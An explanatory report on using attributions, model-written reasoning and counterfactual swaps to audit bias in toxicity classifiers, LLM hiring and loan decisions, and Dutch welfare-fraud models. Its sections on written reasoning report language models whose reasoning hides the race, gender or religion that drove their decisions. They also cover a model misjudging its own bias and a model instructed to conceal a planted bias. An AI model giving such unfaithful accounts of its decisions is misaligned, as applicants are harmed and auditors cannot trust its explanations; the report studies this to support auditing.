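Wang and colleagues tested 16 variants of explanation methods on five models and two collections of online comments, Civil Comments and Jigsaw. They trained two of the models, BERT and RoBERTa, on labelled comments. They asked the other three, the general language models Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, whether each comment was toxic. They left out comments with slurs, because a slur can be fair evidence of toxicity.

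For each comment, the researchers took the attribution of the identity word. If there were several, they used the attribution with the largest absolute value. They then calculated the correlation between these attributions and individual unfairness. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one. The table shows the results for race in Civil Comments.

| Explanation method | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
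|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, ignoring the sign | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients, norm | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients, mean | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Gradient, norm | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 |

*Attention* uses weights inside the network that control how much the processing of one word draws on each of the others. A network represents each word as hundreds of numbers, and gradient methods produce an attribution for each number. "Norm" and "mean" are two ways to combine these attributions into a single number for the word. In the mean, positive and negative values cancel out. The norm is the square root of the sum of the squares, so it measures the total size of the effect and ignores its direction.

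Occlusion and the gradient norms did well across most models and types of bias. Wang and colleagues conclude that such methods can effectively detect biased predictions. That conclusion is reasonable for BERT, where a correlation of 0.66 accounts for about 44% of the variation in individual unfairness. For Qwen3-4B, the best correlation was 0.32, which accounts for only about 10%, so anyone who relied on the attributions alone would misjudge many individual predictions.

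Occlusion has an advantage here because deleting an identity word is much like replacing it. Kernel SHAP did worse than one might expect from a method that approximates Shapley values. It took less than half as long as occlusion, which runs the classifier once for every word, so it probably used too few samples for a good approximation.

Methods that scored well on the usual tests, which remove the highest-ranked words, also did not always detect bias well. DecompX, which tracks each word's contribution through the layers of the network, scored best on these tests for BERT, but its correlation with individual unfairness was only 0.40. The tests cover all the words in a comment, while an auditor looking for racial bias needs correct attributions for a few of them.

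If an auditor already has a list of identity words and replacements, running the swaps is more direct than explaining the decisions, and often faster. Occlusion took 4.2 seconds per comment with Qwen3-4B, while a swap needs only one or two extra runs. Explanations would be more useful to an auditor whose list is incomplete. Wang and colleagues tested this case for gender by looking only at attributions for pronouns such as "he" and "she", while measuring unfairness with 222 words for each gender. The methods worked about as well as before.

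The researchers also showed explanations of 48 predictions to a small group of annotators, who rated how much each prediction seemed to rely on racial bias. The correlation between these ratings and individual unfairness was 0.43 for occlusion that ignored the sign, but only 0.12 for the norm of input-times-gradient, whose explanations the annotators found easiest to interpret. The sample is too small to rank the methods reliably, but the result is a reason to avoid choosing an explanation because people find it clear.

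### Choosing a fair model and training one

A company might use explanations to choose the fairest of several classifiers. Wang and colleagues compared seven versions of each trained classifier and four versions of each prompted one. They had modified most of these versions to reduce bias. They ranked the versions by the average size of the attributions for identity words on one set of comments, and checked the ranking against individual unfairness on another set.

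No explanation method was consistently as good as measuring individual unfairness on the first set. For the prompted models, that measurement predicted the order perfectly. The researchers suggest that changes meant to reduce bias also alter the attributions in other ways, so the sizes of the attributions are no longer comparable between models. An auditor can therefore use attributions to find suspicious decisions by one classifier, but shouldn't conclude that a classifier with smaller attributions is fairer.

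Developers can also build attributions into training. To the usual training error, *L*(task), Wang and colleagues added a penalty for large attributions on identity words:

*L* = *L*(task) + *α* × *L*(attribution).

The number *α*, which sets the strength of the penalty, was chosen for a good balance between accuracy and fairness, whereas an earlier study with less encouraging results had considered only accuracy.

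The penalty consistently narrowed the gap in missed toxic comments and reduced several other disparities, depending on the attribute. With integrated gradients, for example, the racial gap in missed toxic comments fell from 8.9 to 2.1 percentage points, while accuracy fell from 79.0% to 78.0%. Individual unfairness fell from 3.6 to 3.0 points. But the gap in accuracy between the groups grew from 1.6 to 3.3 points, even in the version the researchers had selected to keep that gap small. The penalty is useful, but developers still need to measure each kind of disparity separately.

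Developers can also train a model so that its attributions hide a bias that remains in its decisions. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated their first test on BERT models trained with the penalty. Occlusion and most gradient norms still tracked individual unfairness about as well as before. Attention became much less informative, especially when the penalty was itself based on attention, and integrated gradients did worse when the penalty was based on gradients. An auditor should therefore avoid relying on the method that the developer used in training. However, the researchers had trained these models to be fairer, and a developer trying to hide a bias might defeat more of the methods.

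### Asking a language model whether it was biased

Asking a language model whether its decision was biased is simpler than running these experiments, but it worked poorly in a test by Wang and colleagues. They had Qwen3-4B classify 4,000 comments that mention race and then asked it whether stereotypes or biases had influenced each answer. The 86 answers it flagged had an average individual unfairness of 0.07 percentage points, compared with 2.59 for the rest, so the model had mostly flagged the wrong ones.

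GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, judged the same predictions and flagged 399, which averaged 4.42 points, compared with 2.35 for the rest. For comparison, the researchers flagged the half of the predictions with the largest gradient norms on identity words. These averaged 5.02 points, and the other half averaged 0.09.

However, the gradient's success may come partly from the classifier's confidence. When a classifier is almost certain, small changes in any word barely change its probability, and swapping an identity word probably won't change it much either. Gradients and individual unfairness could then both be low because the classifier was certain, whether or not it relied on race. Comparing the gradient's ranking of predictions with a ranking by confidence alone would show how much the attributions add.

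### From patterns in the data to patterns in use

Wang and colleagues started with a list of identity words. *UNMASK*, the method with which Ravuru and Srivastava searched for unplanted shortcuts, begins without one. Its main steps are:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes patterns, each written as a small program.
2. Another language model checks the programs, and the first rewrites the faulty ones. Removing these and the duplicates reduced 625 proposals to 172 in the main experiment.
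3. The programs run on the labelled examples. A pattern stays in only if it is associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. The researchers kept the ten best.
4. The classifier labels examples that contain the pattern but belong to a different category. If it relies on the pattern, it should choose the associated label unusually often.
5. A language model edits the pattern out of a text with as few changes as possible. The program confirms that the pattern has gone, and another language model checks that the correct label is still the same.
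6. The researchers compare the classifier's probabilities before and after the edit. They count a pattern as used if the probability of the associated label falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

The main experiment was on contradictions between sentences. The figure of 2.86 for the word "never" is an *odds ratio*, which compares the odds of a contradiction (the number of contradictions divided by the number of other pairs) with and without the word. In Ravuru and Srivastava's detailed results, the figure is for a longer list of negations that includes "never", "no" and "not". About 53% of the pairs with one of these words in the second sentence are contradictions, compared with about 28% of the other pairs.

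RoBERTa used only six of the nine patterns that BERT used, although both were trained on the same examples. Both models used the negations, and removing them lowered the probability of "contradiction" by about 8 points.

The strongest association in the data failed the test for both classifiers. When the first sentence contains a word such as "always" or "every" and the second contains one such as "never" or "no", the odds of a contradiction are ten times as high. Ravuru and Srivastava take the failure as evidence that a strong association doesn't guarantee that a classifier uses it. That is true in general, but this example is weak support for it because the reported average shift was still 7.4 points, close to that of several confirmed patterns. Only 1% of contradictions contain the pattern, so there may have been too few examples to confirm a real effect.

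Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the method to toxic comments. Six of the ten patterns it found were lists of words for religions, ethnic groups or sexual orientations, and editing these out lowered BERT's toxicity scores by 43 to 52 points. Wang and colleagues measured a much smaller average shift for race, 3.2 points, but the two tests make different comparisons. Replacing "Black" with "white" compares two groups, while removing every reference to race compares a comment about a group with one that mentions none. A classifier that raised the toxicity score equally for any mention of race could show no shift in the first test and a large one in the second.

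The larger figures are also upper limits, because the language model removed all of the patterns in a comment together, so part of the shift credited to an identity word may have come from an insult beside it. Better evidence that the patterns matter in combination comes from retraining the last layer of BERT on comments balanced across the patterns, which raised its accuracy on its worst combination of identity and label from 59.0% to 71.8%.

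### Written reasoning as an explanation

Companies also use general language models as yes-or-no classifiers, for instance to decide which applicants to interview. Such a model can write out its reasoning before it answers, and a recruiter may treat this text as the explanation for the decision. Counterfactual tests can check the written reasoning just as they check attributions. If changing a candidate's race changes the decision, the reasoning should mention race.

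*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tests language models on real résumés, with the names changed to signal a Black or white, male or female candidate. Every prompt included a warning against discrimination. With short, simple instructions, the differences in interview rates were close to zero, as earlier studies had found. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points. Whenever there was a clear difference, it favoured Black over white candidates and women over men.

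When Karvonen and Marks removed all language about diversity from the description of Meta, the differences remained about the same, so companies' statements about diversity don't seem to explain the direction of the differences. Karvonen and Marks don't offer a confirmed explanation.

The researchers checked the models' reasoning for signs of the bias with a keyword search and a review by GPT-4o, and neither method found a justification that mentioned race or gender. They then looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet had changed its decision when the demographic signal changed, and the reasoning in those cases never mentioned race or gender either.

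Asking a model for its reasoning can also change its decision, whereas calculating an attribution cannot. Given the description of Meta, three leading models favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points when they answered only "yes" or "no". The difference was not measurable when the models had to reason first, but it returned when the researchers also told them to accept only the top 10%. A company that tests a model without reasoning but uses it with reasoning, or the reverse, may therefore measure a different bias from the one its applicants face.

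### Searching for biases that the reasoning omits

Karvonen and Marks decided in advance to test race and gender. Arcuschin and colleagues automated the choice of attributes and looked for any that affect decisions without appearing in the reasoning. They tested seven language models on hiring, loan approval and university admission. Another language model read 30 applications from each task and proposed attributes that might matter. For each attribute, a language model wrote two versions of many applications, one with the attribute and one without it or with its opposite.

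The statistical test uses only the pairs in which the decision differs. In a hypothetical example, a model judges 1,000 loan applications with and without the attribute. It approves 70 applicants only when the attribute is present and 30 only when it is absent. If the attribute had no effect, the 100 changed decisions should split about evenly, and a split as uneven as 70 to 30 would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 tries. The effect is the difference between the approval rates, here 40 out of 1,000, or 4 percentage points. The researchers also divided the significance threshold by the number of attributes tested, because a few attributes would otherwise pass by chance.

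An attribute counted as unmentioned if the model cited it as a reason in no more than 30% of the pairs with different decisions, so the model could still cite an "unmentioned" attribute in some pairs. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, cited religion in 12.4% of the pairs where changing the applicant's religion changed its loan decision.

In one of these pairs, the two applications differed only in a single sentence about the applicant's religion. The model rejected one and approved the other. In its reasoning for the rejection, it treated the debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem. In its reasoning for the approval, it accepted the same ratio because the applicant was otherwise creditworthy. Either explanation would look like an ordinary credit decision if read alone.

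Another pair of applications described a janitor who reported an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 called the income exceptionally high for a janitor, raised the possibility of fraud and rejected him. When it described him as African American, the model called the income strong and approved him. Over 1,490 applications, the minority version was approved 6 percentage points more often, and the reasoning cited ethnicity in only 1.7% of the pairs with different decisions. A single pair is weaker evidence than these overall results, because a language model may give different answers to the same application by chance.

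Across all models and tasks, Arcuschin and colleagues found 52 effects, which ranged from 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points and averaged 3.4. Some of these came from different tests of the same attribute. For example, one test signalled gender with pronouns and another with first names. All the gender effects favoured women, and all the race or ethnicity effects favoured minorities. The search also found attributes that an auditor might not have thought to test, such as the formality of a loan application.

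To find out how often the search would miss a bias, the researchers instructed one model to favour or disfavour particular attributes. When they also told the model to conceal this in its reasoning, the search detected 34 of 40 biases. When they told it to state the bias openly, the search correctly excluded all 40. These planted biases were probably easier to detect than the smallest biases models learn by themselves.

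A model that mentions an attribute isn't necessarily fairer than one that doesn't. Grok 4.1 Fast often speculated about applicants' backgrounds, sometimes adding that they were irrelevant to the loan, so the search excluded many attributes for that model without establishing that they had no effect. An auditor needs to read the reasoning to see which attributes the model mentions, and also compare the decisions to see which attributes change them.

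### Résumés without names

Many employers remove names from applications to prevent discrimination. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is enough. They wrote 100 résumés for real job advertisements in Singapore, without names or other explicit identifiers. They then created versions with languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that people there associate with Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men or women, keeping the qualifications and work experience the same. Eighteen language models evaluated the resulting 4,100 résumés, including the originals.

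The models could infer ethnicity and gender from these details almost perfectly. For Gemini 3 Flash, the F1 score for ethnicity was 0.97 with all the details and 0.13 with none, and languages alone were enough to restore the high score. Inferring gender required a combination of details. Its F1 score was 0.47 with languages only, 0.77 with activities added and 0.98 with all the details. A test that swapped only names would have missed these proxies.

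The models also treated the groups differently. In one experiment, they compared each résumé with its original. In another, they scored every résumé from 1 to 100, and the researchers recorded how often each group received the top score for a job. In both experiments, the gap between the most and least successful groups averaged 6 to 7 percentage points. Résumés with details associated with Chinese men most often came first, and those associated with Malay and Indian candidates tended to come last. These results differ from those of Karvonen and Marks, who found preferences for Black candidates and women, so auditors shouldn't assume that language models favour minorities in every country or setting.

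Tan and colleagues also asked the models to explain each decision briefly before making it. The average gap rose slightly, from 6.5 to 7.2 points in the direct comparisons and from 6.3 to 7.2 points in the scoring experiment. Some models improved and others got worse, and the overall increase wasn't statistically significant. Employers have no reason from these results to rely on explanations to reduce bias, though the results don't establish that explanations increase it.

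Some of the added details could be relevant to a job. Membership of a robotics club may suggest technical interest, and the researchers had assigned that activity to men. They answer that the groups ranked in a similar order whether an occupation was dominated by men, by women or by neither. In a further test, only the stated language differed, and all four models tested chose the version associated with Chinese candidates most often. None of the advertisements required a particular language, but a recruiter could think Mandarin would be useful in a country where most people are Chinese, so this test doesn't completely separate ethnicity from skill.

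### What else a swap can change

It is difficult to change one attribute of a text without changing others. In one of the loan applications that Arcuschin and colleagues quote, the applicant asks in the casual version for money to relax and have a good time on holiday. In the formal version, the applicant says that the holiday would let their family recharge. Gemma 3 27B rejected the first and approved the second, but the mention of family may have mattered as much as the tone. The researchers had a language model check the edits for such problems, and it eliminated 42% of the proposed attributes, but some flawed edits evidently got through.

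Karvonen and Marks faced the same difficulty when they signalled race through membership of a college's alumni group. They compared Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, with Georgetown and Emory, where most students are white. The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, but colleges also differ in prestige and academic focus. To test whether race was involved, the researchers used invented scenarios to find the direction in which a model's activations differ between Black and white people, and another for men and women. They then moved the activations for every résumé to the midpoint along these directions. The difference between the colleges nearly disappeared. Prestige alone would not easily explain this change, because the scenarios were unrelated to the colleges in the résumés.

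A counterfactual test also needs a person or a program to propose an attribute to change. UNMASK recovered six of the eight identities that annotators had marked in the toxic comments, but it missed "male" and "female", which are among the first attributes most auditors would check. It can also find only patterns simple enough to express as short programs, which excludes many differences in topic and style. When Arcuschin and colleagues repeated their search five times on one model, they found an effect of gender every time but an effect of English proficiency only four times. A single search that finds no bias is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

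A clean swap can have a large effect even when the classifier isn't being unfair. When Ravuru and Srivastava edited patterns out of toxic comments, removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect, lowering BERT's toxicity scores by 67 points. UNMASK lists these insults as a shortcut alongside the names of religions and ethnic groups. But an insult is often what makes a comment toxic, so a moderation classifier should take it into account.

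## Records of deployed systems: welfare fraud scoring in two Dutch cities

Outsiders rarely get to test the classifiers that public agencies use on real people, and *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes how few independent evaluations exist. But two Dutch cities, Amsterdam and Rotterdam, gave Lighthouse Reports the models they had built to detect welfare fraud. Amsterdam chose a type of model that people can read, and tried to keep bias out of it. Rotterdam's earlier model was much harder to read, and its inputs included language skills and caseworkers' impressions.

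### How Amsterdam's Smart Check scored applicants

In Amsterdam, caseworkers decide which welfare applications to pass on to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit people's homes. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over this first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find faulty applications more reliably and avoid bias against vulnerable groups.

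According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), Amsterdam trained its model on 3,400 past investigations. The labels recorded whether an application had been "investigation worthy". The city admitted that this was open to interpretation, so any unfairness in the old investigations could carry over to the model. The model used 15 features, such as earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. None was an explicitly protected attribute such as gender or ethnicity. The developers also left out age, and avoided postal codes because these can be proxies for ethnicity.

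Smart Check is an *explainable boosting machine*, a model that learns a separate curve for each feature and adds up the results:

log[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = *b* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*₁₅(*x*₁₅).

Here *p* is the estimated probability that an application is worth investigating, *b* is a starting value, and *f*ⱼ is the curve for feature *j*. Training builds the curves from many small decision trees that each use one feature and correct some of the remaining error. Some models of this type also include terms for pairs of features.

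In an invented example, the starting value is −0.3. An applicant's assets add 0.4, the number of addresses adds 0.3, earlier benefits subtract 0.1, and the other twelve features cancel out. The total is 0.3, which corresponds to a probability of 0.57. Smart Check flagged applications that scored above 0.56, so it would flag this one. Without the 0.3 for addresses, the probability would be 0.50 and the application would not be flagged. LIME and Kernel SHAP estimate contributions from outside the model, but these contributions are the terms the model itself adds up, so they are certain to be faithful.

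### The first test by group

The city ran the trained model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff then investigated the flagged applications again, with no consequences for the applicants. The table gives Lighthouse's figures for this original model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
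| False positives as a share of the whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures but Dutch applicants worse by the fourth, because a larger share of the flags on Dutch applications were mistaken. The percentages imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applications and 47% of the Dutch ones counted as worth investigating, and when these shares differ, the measures can't all be equal for both groups. Both shares are surprisingly high, since caseworkers normally flagged only around 7% of people. Either the sample was unusual or the staff who labelled it applied a broad standard.

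The city decided to equalise the third measure, to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The model was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. When the city checked its caseworkers in the same way, it found that they wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch ones.

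### Reweighting the training data

To correct the bias, the city gave some training examples more influence than others. Among the applications labelled worthy of investigation, it raised the weight of those from people with a Western nationality and lowered the weight of the others. Among the applications labelled unworthy, it did the reverse. A standard formula that produces this pattern is

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label).

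Suppose there are 100 Western applicants, 40 of them labelled worthy of investigation, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of them labelled worthy. The formula gives the 40 a weight of 1.25 each and the 60 a weight of 0.83 each, so both groups count as 50. The remaining applicants also count as 50 in each group. In the weighted data, nationality no longer predicts the label, so a feature that is useful only as a proxy for nationality no longer helps the model predict it.

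In the city's next test, false positives made up almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants. But the gap in the false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. The city had not tried to correct any other bias. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and that gap also grew.

A poor model can sometimes be made less biased by several measures at once, although equalising all of them is mathematically impossible. Lighthouse therefore goes too far in concluding that reducing bias by one measure will always increase it by another. *The Mathematical Validation of AI*, a study of Rotterdam's model based on synthetic data, still suggests that such corrections are delicate, because small changes in inputs or weighting could substantially alter the bias across different profiles of welfare recipients.

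### The pilot and the reversal

From June to August 2023, the city used the reweighted model on all incoming applications, and its flags now affected applicants. The bias had reversed for both gender and nationality. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than other applicants. The model also flagged more people for investigation than before, and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted it. In November 2023, the city official responsible for social affairs told the council that he was stopping the pilot.

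The scores were probably too high for the chosen threshold because more than half of the training examples were labeled "investigation worthy", a far larger share than among ordinary applicants. This would explain part of the failure, and raising the threshold would have reduced the number of flags. Lighthouse found the reversal harder to explain. The new applicants may have differed from the earlier ones, the staff who judged the flags may have applied different standards, or the reweighting may have overcorrected.

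Chance may also have contributed to the difference, but even if it did, the city could no longer show that its model was fair. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications in the pilot. If half came from women, and the model wrongly flagged a tenth of the men, a 22% difference would mean that it wrongly flagged about 98 women and 80 men. A gap of that size would arise by chance in roughly one in seven such pilots. If the model wrongly flagged a fifth of the men, the figures would be 195 and 160, and chance would be a much less likely explanation.

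### Why readable curves did not foretell the reversal

City staff could read every curve in Smart Check, but they discovered the biases by counting the wrongly flagged people in each group. The curve for addresses shows how a fourth address changes the score, and it is the same for every applicant. It doesn't show whether Dutch or non-Dutch applicants tend to have more addresses, or how often a flag is wrong in either group.

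The curves become more informative when someone combines them with data about the groups. Because the model only adds, the average gap between groups A and B, measured on the scale of the sum, divides exactly among the features:

gap = Σⱼ [average of *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) in A − average of *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) in B].

If the number of addresses accounted for most of the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, this calculation would identify it as the main proxy. The calculation requires each applicant's features and nationality. It explains only the scores, but whether an applicant is a false positive also depends on the investigators' verdict.

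The curves alone could not have revealed that the bias had reversed. Assuming the city piloted the same reweighted model it had tested, the curves were identical when the groups looked balanced and when the bias had reversed, so the change came from the applicants, the verdicts or chance. But Lighthouse's methodology describes no systematic search of the curves for proxies, and the case therefore doesn't prove that such a search would have missed the original bias against non-Dutch applicants.

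### Gaps in the Amsterdam record

European data protection law prevented the city from releasing data on individual applicants, so Lighthouse sent its tests to city staff, who ran them and returned totals for eight ways of dividing the applicants, such as by gender, Dutch citizenship or parenthood. Lighthouse had to trust these totals, but saw no sign that anyone had altered them. The staff could not recreate their original split between training and test data, and their new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in the city's bias report by more than rounding could explain, though the overall results were similar.

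Totals broken down by one attribute at a time also can't show bias against a combination of attributes. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that a model corrected for nationality might still discriminate against women with a migration background, which the published totals can't confirm or rule out.

The Pulitzer Center article reports that a human reviewed each application alongside the model during the pilot, whereas Lighthouse reports that the model fully replaced the old screening, which left the city unable to compare the two. The Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Dutch algorithm register, describes a staff check on the model's label and dates the pilot from April to July. The entry lists the system as out of use but still claims that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive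 characteristics, and it does not mention that the pilot contradicted this claim.

### What Rotterdam's inputs revealed

Rotterdam used its model from 2017 to 2021 to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients, and each year it investigated roughly the 1,000 with the highest scores. In *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, Braun, Constantaras and colleagues describe how Lighthouse analysed the model, a *gradient boosting machine* with 315 inputs and 500 decision trees. Each tree applies up to nine tests to a person's data to produce a number. The model adds up the numbers from all the trees and converts the total into a score from 0 to 1.

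Unlike Smart Check's curves, these trees combine many features, so the effect of one answer depends on the others. *Rotterdam Risk Scores*, a website that lets visitors run the model, shows the conditions behind a score. For one hypothetical person with a score of 0.6661, it lists more than a hundred, including the number of outgoing emails and the number of words a social worker had written. The list is complete, but hardly anyone could tell from it which conditions mattered.

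The list of inputs was easier to interpret. About 20 of them concerned language, and others recorded caseworkers' judgments, including comments on physical appearance. The Rotterdam Court of Audit had already named fluency in Dutch as a variable that could lead to discrimination. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, argue that scrutiny of the categories could have exposed the biases before the city used the model. Such scrutiny can raise suspicion about an input but can't show how much the model relies on it. For example, the list included whether a person was single, which had little effect on the score.

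Braun and colleagues measured the effects with counterfactual tests. They made two copies of the training data, set an attribute to one value for everyone in the first copy and to another value in the second, and compared how many people in each copy exceeded the high-risk threshold. Some inputs had to change together. For example, a person with no children can't have a teenage child. They found and accounted for more than 130 such dependencies.

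Changing everyone's Dutch from good to poor made people about 2.2 times as likely to exceed the threshold. Changing everyone from a man to a woman made a high-risk score 1.25 times as likely. Changing many attributes at once produced the largest contrast. The profile of a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be flagged as that of a single Dutch man.

Comparing real groups gave different results from changing one feature alone. Parents appeared in the high-risk group 1.7 times as often as their share of the data would predict, but when the researchers gave everyone one child and changed nothing else, the factor was only 1.09. Most of the difference therefore came from other features that parents tend to share. For gender, the other features hid part of the effect. Women scored on average 0.01 higher than men, but changing gender alone produced a difference of almost 0.02.

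The inputs also showed signs of error. One variable stored the language a person spoke as a number, and many people had the code 0, which the city could not explain. People with this code were overrepresented in the high-risk group. Age influenced the score far more than any other variable, and being young raised it, but only 52 people in the training data were under 27. According to Lighthouse Reports, a representative dataset of that size would have contained about 880. The model may therefore have learned its rule for young people from a few atypical cases.

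The tests show that the model depended on language and gender, but not how often it was wrong about each group. Rotterdam had refused to release the training data, and Lighthouse obtained them only because the city had accidentally left them in the source code of some charts. The data did not include fraud labels, so Braun and colleagues could not calculate false positive rates. In Amsterdam, by contrast, Lighthouse had error counts for each group but no individual records. The Rotterdam researchers also had to test the model on its training data, in which about half of the people had broken a rule, compared with 21% in a random sample of recipients. They repeated the tests on synthetic data and mostly got similar results.

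The grounds for calling the model's dependence on language a learned bias come from outside the model. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights holds that selecting people as high risk because of their language is indirect discrimination by origin. Rotterdam also came to regard the language variables as an unacceptable proxy for migrant background, though it pointed out that some residents born in the Netherlands read poorly too. Accuracy is harder to judge because the "fraud" label included unintentional violations. People who struggle with Dutch may well make more mistakes on forms, so language could predict the label without indicating intent to cheat.

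### Current duties under EU law

The EU's AI Act gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of significant decisions based on certain high-risk systems, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page. The Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, but according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules for these high-risk systems apply only from 2 December 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, allows more developers and users of AI systems to process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only exceptionally, where strictly necessary and with safeguards.

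## What can be proved about attributions when features are correlated

Rotterdam's model had no field for migrant background, but its language variables carried some of the same information. When features overlap like this, an explanation has to divide the credit among them, and two correct calculations can divide it differently. Researchers have studied this problem in examples small enough to solve exactly, where they can determine what an attribution does and doesn't establish.

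### Two explanations of one proxy

Suppose a moderation classifier receives two features. *H* is 1 if moderators have removed earlier posts by the author, and 0 otherwise. *T* is 1 if the post contains a certain phrase, and 0 otherwise. In the data, authors with removed posts always use the phrase and nobody else does, so *T* always equals *H*, and each is 1 in half the posts. The classifier ignores *T* and outputs the value of *H* as its score. One post has both features equal to 1, so its score is 1.

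Shapley values depend on how one fills in a feature that isn't yet known. *Interventional* values draw it from all the data, which breaks its correlation with the known features, while *conditional* values draw it only from cases that match the known features, which preserves the correlation.

| What is known | Expected score, correlation broken | Expected score, correlation respected |
|---|---|---|
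| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *H* only | 1 | 1 |
| *T* only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

If the calculation breaks the correlation, *H* adds 0.5 whether it comes first or second, so *H* receives 0.5 and *T* receives 0. If it preserves the correlation, whichever feature comes first adds 0.5 and the second adds nothing, because the value of either feature determines the other. Each feature therefore receives 0.25, the average over the two orders.

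Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use an equivalent example to argue for the interventional version. They distinguish the real characteristics of a case from the numbers entered into the program. In the world, the phrase and the removed posts always go together, but one can enter any combination into the program, and changing *T* never changes the score. By this argument, an attribution of 0.25 for *T* is a mistake.

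Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that both versions are correct answers to different questions. The interventional values are true to the model, and the conditional values are true to the data. The difference is easy to see if we add two more classifiers, one whose score equals *T* and one whose score is the average of *H* and *T*. All three give the same score to every real post. The conditional values are 0.25 and 0.25 for all three, while the interventional values differ:

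| Score equals | Interventional value of *H* | Interventional value of *T* |
|---|---|---|
| *H* | 0.5 | 0 |
| *T* | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average of *H* and *T* | 0.25 | 0.25 |

### Which version suits which audit

Northside, the hypothetical platform that promised to judge posts by their words alone, would break that promise by using the first classifier but not the second. An auditor needs the interventional values to tell the two classifiers apart. The conditional values would wrongly suggest that the first relied partly on the text and that the second used the author's record. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) warns of false accusations like the second in fairness audits. In its example, a linear model for predicting diabetes ignored seven of the ten variables, but the conditional method gave all seven a non-zero attribution.

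Conditional values suit an auditor who wants to know whether the scores carry information about a characteristic, even one the classifier never receives. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They then included body mass index in the explanation, although it was not an input to the model. Its interventional value was zero, but its conditional value was not, because body mass index is correlated with the other features. An auditor could include migrant background in an explanation in the same way. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a plain analysis of correlations can also identify proxies.

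They also compared the two versions on a model that predicts whether borrowers will default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and set them to their averages one by one. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This was almost guaranteed, because for a linear model the interventional value is

*φ*ᵢ = *β*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *μ*ᵢ),

where *β*ᵢ is the feature's weight and *μ*ᵢ its average. That is exactly how much the model's output changes when someone sets the feature to its average. The conditional version did better when the aim was to learn about the world. In a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response to a drug, the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40.

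Interventional values also have a weakness, because calculating them requires running the classifier on posts with *H* = 1 and *T* = 0, which never occur. Sarpong and Commey report that Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional version for risk management because such impossible inputs can produce implausibly large attributions for highly correlated features.

Weaker correlations may also make explanations less reliable. In the blog post *Explainability in machine learning*, Bank of England staff members Cickovic and Serafino simulated data with 50 features and an outcome that was a weighted sum of them plus noise. They trained four kinds of model and ranked the features with SHAP, LIME and two other methods. When the features were independent, the rankings agreed almost perfectly with the weights used to generate the data. When the typical correlation was about 0.2, the median rank agreement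 usually fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. However, the models may have learned different weights, so some of the disagreement may come from the models rather than the explanations.

### Features that correct other features

A proxy at least predicts the label. A classifier can also give weight to a feature that predicts nothing by itself. Suppose the harshness of a post's language is the sum of the post's hostility and the author's habitual harshness, because some people swear at everyone. A classifier that receives the harshness and the habit can recover the hostility exactly:

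hostility = harshness − habit.

A post with a harshness of 7 has a hostility of 6 if the author's habit is 1, but only 2 if the habit is 5. The weights on harshness and habit are 1 and −1, so the author's history counts as much as the post. But if people who swear habitually are no more hostile than others, their history alone does not help predict whether a post is hostile. The history is a *suppressor variable*, a feature that has no association with the label but improves prediction by removing noise from another feature. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses the same subtraction to show that a weight can be a misleading measure of importance.

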